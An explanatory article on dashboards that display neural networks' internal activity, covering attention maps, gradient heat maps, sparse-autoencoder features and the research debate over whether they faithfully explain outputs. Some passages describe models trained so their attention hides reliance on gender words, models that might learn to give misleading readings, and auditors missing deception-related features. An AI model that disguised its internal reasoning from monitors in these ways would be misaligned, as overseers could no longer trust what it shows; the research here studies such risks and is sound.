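# Dashboards that show a neural network's internal activity, and how people read them

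## What does a dashboard of a model's internal activity show, and who looks at it?

A dashboard of a model's internal activity is a screen that displays measurements from inside a neural network next to the network's input or output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, set by an automatic training procedure. People design the procedure, but they do not decide what the network learns from it, and they cannot tell from the output alone how the network produced it. *Interpretability* is the field that studies what networks learn and how they produce their outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field for its use in AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models do and what anyone understands of them the "interpretability gap". A dashboard shows some of the field's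 measurements to people who use or supervise a model.

A dashboard's usefulness depends on whether its measurements reflect what produced the model's output and whether readers draw the right conclusions from them. Researchers have run only a few user studies of live displays for language models, so most of the evidence on misreading comes from studies of static heat maps for image and text classifiers.

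### One sentence through a language model

A language model is a network that continues text, and most current ones use a design called the *transformer*. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, with the example text "Data visualization empowers". The software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, according to *transformers explained again*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and works only with numbers from then on.

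The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, all with the same build. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither part replaces the vectors it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, one per token (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). The running total is called the *residual stream*. Every part of the model reads from it and writes to it, so it is a convenient place to take measurements.

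*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head uses the residual stream to compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update "powers", a head compares its query with the keys of all four tokens and turns the results into four weights that sum to 1. The head then adds the weighted sum of the four values to the residual stream. "Data" is the first token, so it can draw only on itself, because a mask blocks all later tokens.

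The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, passes every entry through a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are *neurons*. The *activation* of a neuron, or of any other unit in the network, is its value for a given input, and a layer's activations together form a vector.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into *output probabilities*. The software draws one token from these, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading candidates. In one screen from the tool that Cho and colleagues built, which runs GPT-2 live in a web browser, a low temperature gives "visualize" 73.27%, "create" 15.69%,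 "see" 6.55%, "make" 2.28% and "easily" 2.20%. At a high temperature, the same five candidates all get between 18% and 23%. The probabilities on a dashboard therefore depend partly on the temperature slider, which changes nothing inside the layers because it acts on the scores after the last layer has finished.

### Three things a screen can show

Some screens mark up the input. An *attention map* shows how much weight the model gives each earlier token when it computes the current one. A *heat map*, or saliency map, estimates how much each word or pixel mattered to the output, for instance by working backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would affect it. Attention weights exist as soon as the model has processed a token, so a screen can show them live. A heat map requires the output it explains and extra computation, so it normally accompanies a finished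 answer.

Other screens show the activity of internal units. These may be neurons or *features*, which are directions in activation space that correspond, at least roughly, to concepts a person can name. Researchers turned to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Running the model produces the activations, so they can appear live, but somebody must have worked out in advance what each unit responds to in order to label it. For features, somebody must usually also have trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

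A dashboard can also reduce thousands of activations to a single reading for one named property, such as the user's presumed age, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If h is the activation vector and φ is a direction that represents the property, the reading is the product φᵀh, which measures how far h extends along φ. Researchers find φ beforehand, using examples with and without the property. The product takes so little computation that the dashboard can update it at every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier or direction of this kind, and a *trait score* is such a reading for a behavioural trait. Barez and colleagues treat the product as an approximate measure of a concept's strength, and they list concepts that models do not represent along a single direction.

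Real tools mix these. The experimental screen in Transformer Lab's *Model Activations* shows candidate words with their probabilities, activity layer by layer, and a score for how widely attention spreads. Users click a button, wait for the text and then step through it token by token, so they see the numbers only after the run. The documentation recommends the screen for "understanding why a model produces specific outputs", which overstates what it can show. A layer can be very active without determining the output, and a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. Barez and colleagues write that to show an activation matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. They also sketch a possible design for a monitor that would trace in real time how features feed into one another and halt a dangerous answer.

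### From the webcam to the chatbot

Viewers for activations existed before today's chatbots. *ActiVis* (2017), a paper on a viewer for large industrial models, lists a program by Tzeng and Ma as one of the first. That program drew each neuron as a node. The paper also mentions a website where Karpathy displayed the activations of every layer.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes an open-source toolbox that shows the activations of an image classifier as it runs on live webcam video. The classifier sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. One of its layers, conv5, has 256 channels, each of which produces a 13 by 13 grid of activations in the same spatial arrangement as the picture. The toolbox tiles all 256 grids on one screen. A person moving in front of the camera can watch the activations in channel 151 move with their face,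 although none of the 1,000 classes is a face. Unlike photographs, live video also revealed that camera noise alone made the output probabilities jump around when no object from the 1,000 classes was in view, while many of the detectors in conv5 held steady.

By 2017 the public could play with similar displays. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) describes a small network that runs in a web page for students, and Kogan's *What Neural Networks See* (2017) offered another camera-driven view of a network's layers. These were tools for learning and exploring, and their users did not have to decide from the display whether to accept a network's answer.

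In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), both at Harvard, proposed instruments for people who do have to decide. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the idea grew out of a question that Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese about what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms of address. She would not have noticed this in English, where "you" has no gender.

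Viégas and Wattenberg note that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers because people use a machine more safely when they know its state. A Tesla's touchscreen also shows the cars, lanes and pedestrians that the software has detected, which helps the driver judge how far to trust it. Tesla's engineers designed that representation of the road into the system, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that neural networks form comparable ones through training alone. They cite a language model that was trained only on transcripts of Othello games and learned to represent the board. If chatbots form similar representations of people and conversations, a dashboard could display them.

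Viégas and Wattenberg think two of a network's internal representations matter in almost every application. The *User Model* is the network's representation of the person using it. A 53-year-old Londoner who asks for fashion advice, for example, would want to know if the answer suits a teenager in Cleveland. The *System Model* is the network's representation of itself, in a loose sense that doesn't imply consciousness. It includes whether the network is producing fiction or fact, or doing anything like deceiving the user. Readers can't always tell this from the text, and asking a chatbot to describe itself may not be enough, because Viégas and Wattenberg say it may contain information that it "cannot or will not express".

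Viégas and Wattenberg's argument depends mostly on the conjecture, which had little support in 2023. They called the argument "tentative and untested", had run no user studies, and had no specific evidence of a User Model or a System Model in any large system. As they concede, a purely statistical text generator with a long enough memory would also switch gender at the word "dress", so the Portuguese episode does not supply that evidence. However, they need less than the full conjecture, since a useful gauge may only require that some function of the activations has a general effect on behaviour.

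Two years later, Viégas and Wattenberg had stronger evidence. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they cited experiments that used internal representations to control a model's output. They also cited TalkTuner, a prototype from their own laboratory that displays a chatbot's internal model of its user in real time, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They still called it a "wide open" question which readings help users, and when.

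The comparison with a fuel gauge is also imperfect because a mechanic can check the gauge against the tank, but nobody can directly inspect what a needle marked "fiction" is supposed to measure. The nearest substitute is to raise or lower the internal value and see whether the text becomes more or less fictional.

Viégas and Wattenberg expect readings to fluctuate, and they consider this useful. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the software models the road imperfectly. A chatbot display that wavered between "adult" and "child" would likewise prompt the user to clarify. They are less sure that a display should show every accurate reading, because a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. They also recognize that a malicious user could use the readings to push a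 chatbot towards harmful output, and that a model might learn to produce misleading readings. They think the benefits of a readout outweigh the first danger, based on an analogy with speedometers, and leave the second for further study.

### Who looks at the screen

Weaver asks whether these dashboards are for everyday users, the companies that profit from them or the institutions that oversee them. What makes a display good depends on the answer. A *reviewer* is a person who uses a display to judge a model or its output, and may be a chat user, a professional or a safety auditor.

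A chat user wants to know what the system has assumed about them and whether to believe its answer. They typically have a few seconds to look at the dashboard and no training in machine learning. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest plain dials and lights for these users and advise against cartoon figures, which imply more than the data justify.

A professional has expertise in the subject and is accountable for the decision. For example, a clinician with a scan and a classifier's diagnosis needs the display to help her tell when the classifier is right and when it is wrong. A general sense of how the classifier works is not enough for her to do that. The diagnosis can be wrong even when a heat map highlights the lesion, though the highlighting may look like confirmation.

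A safety auditor examines the model itself, across many conversations. Barez and colleagues distinguish auditing during evaluation from monitoring during use, which involves checking activations for behaviour such as lying and sycophancy and therefore has to be scalable and robust. Auditors look for faults such as planted backdoors or a model's awareness that it is being tested, and their priority is recall, the share of real problems they catch. They can miss problems in features they don't inspect. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer, while features with harmless-looking labels continue to contribute to deception.

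Students are also a large audience, but they are learning how attention works, which is a different skill from spotting a model's wrong answers. Cho and colleagues report more than 490,000 users of their live tool. In their study of 90 participants, it taught non-experts more about transformers than a blog post or a video did.

### Trust, reliance, calibration and faithfulness

*Trust* is a person's expectation that a model's output will be good enough to act on. *Reliance* is whether the person then accepts the output. People can say they distrust a model and still click "accept", so experimenters measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong outputs. *Calibration* is how closely a person's beliefs about a model match its behavior. *Faithfulness* is how accurately a display reflects what caused the model's output.

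Faithfulness does not guarantee calibration. The 2015 toolbox, for example, shows a channel's live activations next to the nine training images that excited that channel most. For channel 2 of conv5, those images show dog faces, but the channel also responded when the webcam showed flowers on a blanket, which appear in none of the nine. A viewer who relied on the nine images would naturally but wrongly label the channel a "dog detector". The activations on the screen were still accurate, and they belonged to the computation behind the network's answer because this network has a single path from input to output.

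A heat map that neatly outlines the dog in a photograph is easy to read, but it may show little about the image classifier it is meant to explain. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that, with some methods, scrambling what the network has learned hardly changes the map, which mostly traces the photograph. In 2026, Barez and colleagues gave the same warning about language models, where a feature with a coherent, plausible label may have no causal effect on what the model goes on to compute.

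## How are attention maps and heat maps made, and do they show what drove the output?

An attention map displays the weights that a head computes by comparing a token's query with the keys. Each comparison multiplies two vectors and gives one score. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, gives the formula that turns these scores into weights:

α_i = softmax(q_i·k_1/√d, q_i·k_2/√d, ..., q_i·k_N/√d)

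Here q_i is the query at position i, k_1 to k_N are the keys, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose an attention head is updating the last of three tokens, and the scores after division by √d are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map shows these weights as lines of varying thickness or squares of varying shade.

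The weights depend only on the differences between scores, because softmax cancels any constant added to all of them. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 therefore give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights also always sum to 1, so a head must distribute all its weight even when no token is useful. Several of the GPT-2 heads that Vig displays put much of their weight on the first token, which he thinks is probably "null attention".

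If a second head has the order reversed, its weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the average of the two heads is about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. A map of the average shows equal attention to the first and third tokens, even though each head gives one of them 0.67 and the other 0.09.

### How viewers lay out heads and layers

Vig's viewer, BertViz, shows each head's attention separately. Its head view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with one colour per head. Its model view shows thumbnails in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Its neuron view shows how the entries of the query and key vectors combine into an attention weight. The number of patterns makes them difficult to inspect. BERT-Large, a 2018 transformer that reads whole passages rather than generating text, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input.

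Some of these patterns are easy to describe. One GPT-2 head links each word to the word before it, and another spreads its weight evenly over the preceding words. Vig also gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". In the model's continuations, "She" referred to the nurse and "He" to the doctor. Vig found a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor", and he presents it as a possible source of gender bias. The match between the head's weights and the continuations makes this plausible, but he did not change the head to see whether the continuations changed too.

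BertViz shows one input at a time, while *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows what a head does across many sentences. It plots the queries and keys of many tokens as points in one scatterplot per head, and places the plots for all heads in a grid. A query and a key that lie close together usually have a high weight between them. The match is approximate because the software reduces vectors with 64 entries to two or three dimensions. It also shifts all of a head's keys towards the queries to make the plot readable. This leaves the weights unchanged because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query.

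One of the five machine-learning researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed hoped that attention maps would "help you notice when the model is looking at the wrong thing". The maps alone can't do this because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, they show only the weighting between tokens and not the information that flows between them.

Displays for people outside machine learning usually show one number per word, which requires averaging attention weights. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues built a browser extension that highlights words in medical abstracts. It averages the attention heads in the last layer of XLNet, a transformer, so it discards the earlier layers and the differences between heads. The five medical experts who tried it gave the highlights low ratings for usefulness.

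*Attention rollout*, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), also accounts for the earlier layers. For each layer, it averages the heads and mixes the result in equal parts with a matrix in which every token keeps its own vector, which represents the residual stream. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. In the example, this mixing changes the third token's averaged weights to 0.19, 0.12 and 0.69. If the second token splits its weight evenly between the first token and itself, and a second layer repeats the same weights, rollout gives the third token 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47.

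The 2020 tests found that rollout matched input gradients and the effect of blanking out each word more closely than raw attention did. However, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these tests lacked a benchmark independent of the network being studied. The paper's method combines gradients with relevance scores to make a separate map for each possible answer, whereas rollout gives the same map for every answer.

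Rollout also uses only the model's attention weights. It ignores the MLPs, and it averages the heads before combining the layers, which hides any opposition between them. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes that the multiplication assumes tokens mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Researchers still use the method with that caveat. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that terms such as "information flow" refer to rollout's calculation, not to the exact path of the model's hidden states.

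### A large weight on a tiny vector

Even a map of one head in one layer leaves out half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. A token's contribution is therefore its weight times this vector. Give the three tokens vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, their contributions have lengths of about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09. The first token would be the darkest on an attention map, yet the second contributes seven times as much.

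Kobayashi and colleagues measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. The vector lengths explain why, because large weights on separators tended to fall on short vectors (the rank correlation between weight and length was -0.69), so little information came through.

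For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only -0.06. The lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average, so for most words the weight is a fair guide to the contribution within that head. It is somewhat less reliable for common words, because BERT tends to give them shorter vectors without giving them smaller weights. Even a long vector may not affect the output, because another long vector pointing in the opposite direction can cancel it out, and later layers may not use the sum.

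### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest heat map for an image classifier uses the gradient of one output score S, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel x_p:

g_p = ∂S/∂x_p

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, and the software colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. The same calculation works for words in a text, using the vectors that represent them.

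A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much that pixel contributed. For example, a network might score a two-pixel image as S = tanh(4x₁) + 0.1x₂. With both pixels at 1, the first contributes 0.999 of the total score of 1.099, but its gradient is only 0.005 because tanh is nearly flat there. The second pixel's gradient is 0.1, so a gradient map would colour the second pixel almost twenty times as strongly as the first.

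*Integrated gradients* fixes this case. It starts from a baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel. The two pixels then get 0.999 and 0.1, which add up to the change in the score. The result depends on which baseline someone chooses.

Gradient maps of photographs are also often speckled and unstable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) explains this with a one-layer model S = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. If the slope H′ changes quickly, a slight change in the picture changes the whole map. The paper also tests adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause errors. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, this concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, but the classifier's accuracy on normal images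 fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also became less stable in another respect, as they could change even when the output scores hardly changed. Adding a smoothing step inside the network recovered some of that stability. A tidier map may therefore come from a retrained network, in which case it doesn't explain the original one.

*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the speckle by working at a late layer of an image classifier, such as conv5 in the webcam toolbox with its grids of activations, instead of at the pixels. It proceeds as follows:

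1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and take its score before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every activation in the layer.
3. Average the gradients over each channel's grid, which gives one importance weight per channel.
4. At each grid position, multiply every channel's activation by the channel's weight and add up the products.
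5. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the photograph.

If two channels have weights of 0.5 and -0.2, a location where their activations are 4 and 3 has a total of 1.4, so the map lights up there. Where the activations are 0 and 5, the total is -1, which becomes zero. The map is smooth mainly because the grid is coarse. It can mark the region of the dog's head, but it can't show which pixels within that region mattered. Averaging the gradients also discards any differences in a channel's importance across the picture.

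### The sanity checks of 2018

A heat map that highlights the dog in a photo looks right to a person who can see the dog, so its appearance is a poor test of what drove the output. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human judgement. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals.

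Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as random numbers replaced the network's learned weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps barely changed when the higher layers held random numbers, even though the network relies on those layers to tell classes apart. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without identifying objects.

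In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can't learn what a handwritten 3 looks like. Some maps still traced the digit. Integrated gradients did so partly because it multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the digit's shape into the map whatever the network has learned.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can change when the weights change and still misrepresent what the network used. The checks also cover only static maps of image classifiers, so they don't settle anything about attention in language models, which became a separate dispute.

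### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute began in 2019 with text classifiers that differ from today's chatbots. Most used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and passes information along, so the vector at each position can reflect many other words. An attention layer then weighted those vectors, and the classifier made its decision from the weighted sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights are a faithful explanation of a model's prediction, meaning that they show why the model made it. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

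To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention and gradients agreed only weakly on film reviews, at about 0.37, and even less on a set of newsgroup posts, at about 0.1. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that handles each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network blends information from different words before attention acts on it, so a display that colours the original words puts that information in the wrong place.

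Jain and Wallace tested the second requirement by changing the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model had weighted the word "waste" most heavily. They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, they often found very different weights that produced nearly the same output. The main exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words reliably indicated diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving the weight away from those words did change the prediction.

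Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer by their importance to the decision, which is a weaker claim than that it identifies the important words. They erased the vector with the largest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen vector. Erasing the top-weighted vector usually had more effect, but in roughly 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision of their main model. This is partly because documents are redundant. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

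Serrano and Smith erased vectors cumulatively in ranked order, highest first, until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer erasures. Ranking by attention beat random order but often needed more erasures than ranking by gradients. In every model that blended information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without that blending, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Their result is harder to dismiss than Jain and Wallace's result from swapping attention weights, because it doesn't require an explanation to be unique.

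Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights and searched for a new set separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

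They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifier did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, on a scale where 1 is perfect), so attention there was unnecessary and swapping it proved little.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On short film-review sentences it varied little. On hospital records without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the swapped weights for those records less surprising.
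- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours, to find out whether the weights carry information about words that another model can use.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible from the first model's.

The scores of the simpler network (again, 1 is perfect) show how useful it found each set of weights:

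| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

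The original weights helped on all four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. The deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four. However, on full film reviews, the second model scored 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a decision, but they say Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how far attention can move without changing the predictions.

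The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace mean an account of what caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers accept a plausible account, one that makes sense to a person but doesn't necessarily match the computation. They also point out that a second account doesn't make the first one false. Attention may well be good enough for a plausible account, although *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports human experiments that led to the opposite conclusion. A reviewer who has to decide whether the model based its answer on the wrong word needs more than a plausible account, which may even mislead them.

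Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why researchers needed attention to show what drove an output when heat-map methods already existed, as *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts. One reason to use attention in a live display is that heat maps need extra computation.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

The experiments of 2019 left open whether a working model's own attention could mislead an auditor. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built models whose attention could do so. They chose words that a model was not supposed to rely on and penalised the model during training for attending to them. The penalty did not stop the model from using those words in other ways.

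One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the model to use gender. A normally trained recurrent classifier put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right in 96.4% of cases. When training included a penalty for attention to those words, that share fell below 0.01%, while accuracy was 96.7%. The same kind of model was only 93.3% accurate when the gender words were removed, so the penalised model was still using them.

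A gap of three points is small, but the gap was larger on another task, where the label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography. BERT scored 99.9% with almost no attention on the pronouns, against 72.8% when Pruthi and colleagues removed them. The method did not work for every model on a sentiment task. The two smaller models lost much of their accuracy when they put less attention on the relevant words, and only BERT stayed accurate.

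The recurrent models succeeded by passing information between words before applying attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the recurrent gender classifier still got over 99% of cases right, because neighbouring positions already carried the information. A simpler model that could not pass information between words fell to about 50% after the same change. Before that, it had compensated for low attention weights with longer vectors, the factor that Kobayashi and colleagues found missing from attention maps.

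Pruthi and colleagues also showed static attention highlights from the surgeon task to three graduate students, with 50 examples for each way of training the model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with normal attention and none with the disguised attention. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 for the normal version and 2.67 for the disguised one. Three students are too few to establish how often reviewers would be fooled. But the disguise was in the model itself, so reading the highlights more carefully would not have exposed it.

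### What has changed for current language models

These classifiers are very different from a chatbot, which generates text using many heads in many layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers, and still describes how much attention reveals about a model's workings as contested. Its experiments use models that generate text, including GPT-2 and a version of Meta's LLaMA-3.2 with 3.21 billion parameters. The experiments shift 16% to 24% of the attention to other tokens, then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a more direct test than a correlation with gradients, although even the largest of these models is small by 2026 standards.

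*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also holds that establishing a cause requires intervening, not just looking at attention weights. It cites two 2019 studies in which researchers removed heads from transformers. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Heads that put large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while some with lower weights were essential for rare words. A tool that draws the strongest connections in the boldest lines may therefore direct people to the wrong heads.

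An intervention can also mislead if it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. This was part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to swapped attention weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. By this standard, an attention map can be called faithful only for a given model and a given kind of intervention.

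Other researchers try to build models whose attention is easier to trust. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) adds a training penalty that confines attention to particular blocks of text, and claims that this leaves "no gap between explanation and mechanism". That goes too far, because attention is part of the mechanism in every transformer, including those that Pruthi and colleagues trained to produce misleading attention maps. Confining the weights to a block makes the map simpler, but a head can still put a large weight on a tiny vector, and earlier layers may have moved the information to a different token.

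## What do neuron and feature displays show, and how far can their labels be trusted?

Displays of neurons and features are meant to identify the information that an attention map leaves out. They show each unit's activation, a number measured directly during the run, beside a short label such as "harmful requests". The label is a guess, usually written by another language model, about what makes the unit respond.

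### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons *polysemantic*, because no single concept seems to cover everything that activates them. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

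The blog Astral Codex Ten uses three neurons to illustrate how a network can represent concepts with pairs of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watches only neuron 1 sees it respond to cats and chairs and can't find what they have in common. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this network represents no more concepts than it would with one neuron per concept, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

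The code fails when too many concepts occur at once. If there is a fourth neuron and all four are active, the pattern could be "cat" plus the concept on neurons 3 and 4, "chair" plus the concept on 2 and 4, or "bread" plus the concept on 1 and 4. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time, and sparse autoencoders use this condition to recover the concepts.

### From activations to features

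A sparse autoencoder converts a vector of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1, and the two b terms are constants that the autoencoder learns. In the standard version, training minimises this loss over a large collection of text:

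L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with every feature in use, so training leaves most features at zero for any given token. The researcher picks λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, but doesn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn.

The penalty slightly distorts the displayed feature strengths. Suppose h extends a distance of 3 along one feature's direction, which overlaps with no other, and λ is 0.5. That feature's share of the loss is (3 − f)² + 0.5f, which is lowest at f = 2.75, so the display shows 2.75 instead of 3. If h extends only 0.1 along the direction, the loss is lowest at f = 0, and the weak trace of the concept disappears from the display.

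In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a single-layer transformer and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which units were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, cap the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Their example is a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics and represents each token with 768 numbers. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active on any token.

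Kerrigan and colleagues chose the values 6,144 and 8, and different values would have produced different features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that a neuron is part of the model, whereas a feature is a learned approximation of what the model contains. The feature pages don't show anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### What a feature page contains

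Neuronpedia is an open-source website where anyone can look up features from published autoencoders. One page covers a feature of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, measured in the residual stream as it enters layer 8. Such pages have four main parts.

The *top-activating examples* are the snippets in which the feature reached its highest values, with the token responsible marked. The software finds them by running the model on a fixed collection of text. For a similar feature at layer 2, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of web pages. Readers naturally use these snippets to decide what a feature means. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced a feature from Bricken and colleagues' work as representing God, and the sentence that activated it most came from the ancient historian Josephus.

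A *histogram* shows how often the feature takes each value. The top examples all come from its far right end, so they reveal little about weaker activations, which are usually more common. Kerrigan and colleagues align the histogram with their classifier's predictions. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the display shows that the classifier gives "Sports" a high probability whether the feature is weakly or strongly active.

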